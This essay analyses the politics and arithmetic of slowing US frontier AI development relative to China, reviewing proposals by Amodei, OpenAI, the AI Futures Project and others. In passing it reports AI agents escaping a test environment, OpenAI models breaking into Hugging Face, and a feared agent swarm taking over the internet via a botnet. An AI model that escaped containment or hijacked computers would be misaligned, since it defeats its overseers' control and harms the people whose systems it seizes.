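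AI is closer in military value to the hydrogen bomb than to the weapons countries gave up more willingly, so governments would give up a lot of military power by accepting a general limit on it. A narrower ban on AI that escapes its developers' control has a partial precedent, because Nixon's advisers objected that germ weapons could spread in ways nobody intended. But the Soviets built germ weapons despite that danger.

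York's case for waiting depended on the fact that the US had a large atomic arsenal to fall back on, would have detected a Soviet test at once, and could expect years to pass before the Soviets had many hydrogen bombs. Nuclear weapons still protect the US from conquest, but they are a poor response to a wave of cyberattacks. A Chinese laboratory could also start using a new hacking model within weeks, without a test that the US could detect. York's reasoning therefore supports an American slowdown only if the US can see what Chinese laboratories are doing and speed up again quickly.

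York's other argument was that the Soviets would have taken longer without American successes to learn from. This applies better to AI, because DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 much as the Soviet design followed the 1954 explosion.

Washington is less likely to repeat the mistake of the missile gap with AI models, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs and anyone can test them. In 1958 American analysts had no Soviet missiles to examine. A similar mistake is more likely about unreleased models and China's intentions, because there is much less evidence about them.

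The main weakness of the comparison is that AI is a commercial product. Oppenheimer's committee wanted the government to announce that the hydrogen bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Governments were the only customers for such weapons, so Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme with an order and turn some of its laboratories over to cancer research. AI companies, by contrast, have private investors, competitors and more than a billion users. Limiting their models would also limit tools that businesses and hospitals use, and the companies would have strong reasons to resist.

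The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for limiting a technology that also has civilian uses, because it had to leave the drug industry free to work with the same organisms. It bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union used the exception for medical work as cover for its weapons programme, and a limit on AI would probably need a similar exception for ordinary commercial use.

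## How much could the US slow down without losing its lead?

York thought the US could safely delay its hydrogen bomb because it already had atomic bombs and would have years to catch up. The American lead in AI is only months. The US could use some of that lead to slow down, and the time gained would depend on how fast Chinese laboratories kept advancing.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Measure progress in months at the pace American AI was making before any slowdown. Let L be the American lead, c the speed at which Chinese models improve, and u the lower speed the US chooses. A speed of 1 is the old American pace, and 0.5 is half of it. The gap shrinks by c − u every month, so the lead lasts

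L ÷ (c − u) months.

Suppose the US leads by eight months and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. China then closes the gap by half a month each month, so the lead lasts 16 months. If China also slows to three-quarters of full speed, because its companies have less to copy, the gap closes by a quarter of a month each month and the lead lasts 32 months.

For safety, the important figure is how much later the US reaches a dangerous level of AI than it would have at full speed. In the first example, the US makes eight months' progress in 16 months, a delay of eight months. A gentler slowdown does not lengthen the delay. At nine-tenths speed, the lead lasts 80 months, during which the US makes 72 months' progress, so the delay is again eight months. As long as China continues at full speed, the US can delay by no more than its lead without falling behind.

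| American speed | Chinese speed | An eight-month lead lasts | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pause) | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 1 | 80 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Indefinitely | No limit |

These figures apply only if the US uses up its whole lead, which would leave the two countries level and under the most pressure to cut corners. If the US wanted to keep three months of its lead, it could use only five.

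Only L is based on measurement. Most estimates from 2026 put it between four and eight months, though it could be longer if the US has better unreleased models. The US can choose u in principle, but in practice a government would have to set it indirectly, by limiting chips or training runs, and nobody knows exactly how much a given limit would slow progress.

The least certain input is c, China's speed. The November restrictions on rented chips might lower it regardless of the US's own pace. If a chip shortage cut China's speed to 0.8, American companies could also slow to 0.8 and keep their lead indefinitely. But c could also rise. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of models. If the US limited this use of AI while Chinese laboratories began it, China's speed might reach 1.5,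 and an American industry at half speed would lose an eight-month lead in eight months.

### Would slower American progress slow China?

Many opponents of a slowdown think any loss of the US lead is too much. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worry about China gaining even a little.

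Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and he argues that a slowdown would help China do both. China is already ahead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. Amodei wants inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Leavy concludes that Amodei's plan would prevent American companies from competing with Qwen.

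His point about open-weight models is a good objection to applying the same rules to every model. It is a less convincing objection to a slowdown at the frontier, because a law could exempt the weaker models that most companies need for customer support or routine coding.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it, disputes the assumption that China would continue at full speed if the US slowed down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown by American companies would leave Chinese ones with less capable models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Anthropic has itself supported part of this argument, saying in July that its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).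 If China owes much of its progress to copying, that progress should slow when there is less to copy.

The size of the effect depends on b, the share of Chinese progress that comes from American progress. If China would otherwise match the old American pace, its speed becomes 1 − b + bu, and the time the US can gain works out at

L ÷ (1 − b).

With an 8-month lead, the US gains 8 months if China copies nothing, 12 if a third of Chinese progress depends on the US, and 24 if two-thirds does. The 32-month example above corresponds to a share of one half. No one has a good estimate of this share, b, so no one can say which of these figures is closest.

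The effect would also take time to appear. Chinese laboratories could still learn from about eight months of existing American advances, and might continue at full speed until they had matched them. If half of their progress depended on the US, and the US worked at half speed, the gap would fall to four months before Chinese progress slowed. The lead would then last 24 months instead of 32, and the US would gain 12 months instead of 16. That is still more than opponents of a slowdown assume, but the US would not learn whether the theory was right until its lead had halved.

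### What Amodei proposes

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he had changed his mind about the danger, because AI had begun to improve AI so quickly and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

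His view of China had changed much less. In the September essay, as Bauschard paraphrases it, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The first three rows of the table show the same limit, which is correct if China does not slow down. Amodei also expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to avoid, so he thinks slowing down too much would be bad for safety as well as for American power.

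Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. With an eight-month lead, the US could gain one year only if at least a third of Chinese progress depended on the US, and two years only if two-thirds did. If the US slowed to half speed and the slowdown took time to affect China, those shares would rise to a half and four-fifths. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would provide the year or two even if Chinese laboratories never slowed down. Amodei's plan therefore needs the chip controls, even though they make it harder to win Beijing over.

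In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He restated his third step, global coordination, as an attempt to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident channel the two governments had agreed to set up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed three bills on chip controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection that China will win by saying that the US has other ways to hold China back, must weigh that worry against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

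Amodei's most specific proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. This would slow the cycle in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

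The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these steps would slow things down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median results from its model:

| Step | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

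In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use the methods developed in those six weeks.

These forecasts are uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait also rest on a generous assumption, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Taken at face value, Anthropic's training delay uses up about 1 per cent of an eight-month lead. The longer waiting period would use up roughly half of it if every American company complied and China did not slow down. Amodei's legal proposal would therefore slow the US significantly but still leave it ahead, while what Anthropic has done so far is too small to affect the contest with China. Puel had already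 called the September commitments modest, but noted that no laboratory had previously promised to act alone.

### What OpenAI proposes

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

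OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted better would have a lower one. A single number would be easy to write into an agreement. But rewarding an already trained model for solving problems can make it much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity.

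The proposal is meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a test environment. It says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spread that burden across the industry. They would keep American companies from losing ground to one another, but not to DeepSeek or Moonshot unless Chinese companies also accepted the limits or stayed below them.

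OpenAI regards the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries' security, so it has reason to care about the US lead. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, proposes complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, and says that the US should lead. Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. China would have to concede less under this approach than under Amodei's, because it is not tied to keeping China behind. However, the approach doesn't cover what to do if China refuses.

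### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project would do things in a different order. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may". Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing, while finding ways to slow China down.

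Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the danger very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, no slowdown that stays within the lead can provide enough time, and an agreement with China is the only way to get it. If Amodei is right, an agreement would help, but the US could do much of the safety research without one.

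Lifland and colleagues had set out four ways to slow American companies in August:

- **A temporary pause.** The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, with only 5 per cent left for anything else. They would publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so that they could not use it as cover for building stronger models.
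- **Older research assistants.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger, and the government would set a maximum.

The nine-month rule would apply only in the United States, and nine months is slightly longer than most estimates of the American lead. American companies would therefore have to do their research with AI assistants about as good as those available to Chinese laboratories, or somewhat worse. They would still have far more chips, but they would lose the advantage of better models.

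The limit on risk has a different weakness. The proposal's example is a risk to human survival of less than 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed just under that limit would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The number is only an illustration, and Lifland and colleagues admit that assessing risk is subjective. This subjectivity is also why Lifland now prefers limits on computing power to Amodei's idea of blocking models that lack adequate safeguards.

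If the US pauses first, it can control how much of its lead it risks. A complete pause of three months would use up at most three months of an eight-month lead if China continued at its present pace. Losing that much might be reasonable to find out whether Beijing would negotiate. But five years passed between the American proposal to limit missile defences in 1967 and the treaty of 1972, and a pause of even six months would use up most of the lead. Chinese laboratories would also have strong reasons to keep working during the talks, and American officials could argue for months about whether China "seems determined to race". The plan would be safer with a fixed date on which the US would resume unless China had taken some visible step of its own.

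A US pause would not necessarily persuade China to pause. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but the US did not want to stop and kept testing. The main uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's plan is whether China wants a pause too.

### What do safety rules cost?

Most safety laws would not pause AI development. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated how far California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law would set the US back in its competition with China. These mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report what they find and protect whistleblowers.

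Alexander began with an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he thought put the US one to two years ahead. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the testing, because two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, did similar work on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most about 0.1 per cent of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of laws, such as those requiring outside audits. With 2 per cent of its spending going to these costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large.

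By Alexander's conversion, the difference between 10 and 9.8 equals three to six days of lead. The result changes little if his inputs are wrong. If he overestimated the cost of training tenfold, the first set of laws would add 10 per cent to that cost instead of 1, which equals 15 to 30 days. He concedes that many such rules together could matter. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent would make training 2.6 times as expensive, which equals five to ten months and could use up the entire lead in models.

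Alexander's estimate of 1 or 2 per cent is convincing for the laws he had in mind, but it does not cover the proposals of 2026. A 90-day waiting period costs a company little compared with the delay it causes, and a calculation based on training budgets hardly captures that delay. Supporters of Amodei's speed limit therefore cannot cite the estimate in its defence.

Chip policy affects the length of the US lead far more than safety testing does. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much with it. He estimates that smuggling shortens the US lead by six to 12 months. Selling China advanced chips could cut the ratio from ten to about two, which would shorten the lead by another eight to 17 months. He accuses some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, of warning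 about a loss of days while supporting chip sales that could shorten the lead by a year or more. Sacks could reply that chip sales help the US win if winning means getting the world to use American technology. But someone who defines winning that way cannot also oppose safety tests on the grounds that a few days might decide who gets superintelligence.

Alexander even thinks safety rules might help the US. Companies that protect their models against escape also make them harder for Chinese spies to steal, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A small rule that prevented an accident could also spare the industry a much harsher law passed in a panic. These benefits are plausible, though he gives no figures. A single theft of a leading model could easily shorten the US lead by more than several days, so the security rules in SB 53 would need to prevent only a few thefts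 to make up for any delay they cause.

### Is China an excuse for avoiding regulation?

Some critics think the fear of China serves mostly to defeat ordinary laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. His main American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without the ban, the US would lose the AI arms race to China.

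Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first. He says giving up regulation would still make sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules really slow companies down, and moving faster makes the country safer, and he denies all three. Against the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentages on easy tests understate the gap, which still exists when measured in months. But his argument does not depend on the gap vanishing, because a country that abolishes a safety law lives with the consequences for years and may gain only a few weeks of extra lead.

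The claim that good rules do not slow innovation has weaker support. As Abiri notes, much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. A car maker required to cut emissions may invent a better engine, but it is less clear that a 90-day wait would lead an AI company to invent anything. On the third condition, he argues that removing safeguards makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including America's enemies. That is a good reason to keep rules against misuse, though it does not show that every rule does more good than harm.

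The best answer to Abiri is that some ordinary rules could help China where it is already strong. Alexander, who dismisses the cost of safety testing, worries about Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A huge AI company can easily afford this work, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. If national power depends on how widely a country uses AI, as Ding argues, rules on users could do more harm than rules on frontier laboratories. Rules on users may still be worth having, because people are harmed when a faulty program refuses them a job. Chinese companies also bear costs from regulations in their own country.

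Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead as much as most opponents of regulation do, does not want to stop states from regulating AI. He says a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that obeying it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI, but would let Congress override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. That would limit the number of different rules ordinary businesses must follow, while leaving states free to regulate the few companies that could build something catastrophic.

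Karpf objects to letting those companies set the pace of AI at all. He argues that regulation determines which uses of a technology make money, and that a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors will produce the worst results. September's voluntary accord does little to answer this objection, because the companies that signed it still compete for the same customers. A law would bind all companies equally, including any that entered the market later, so a company that wanted to be careful would no longer have to worry that caution would put it at a disadvantage.
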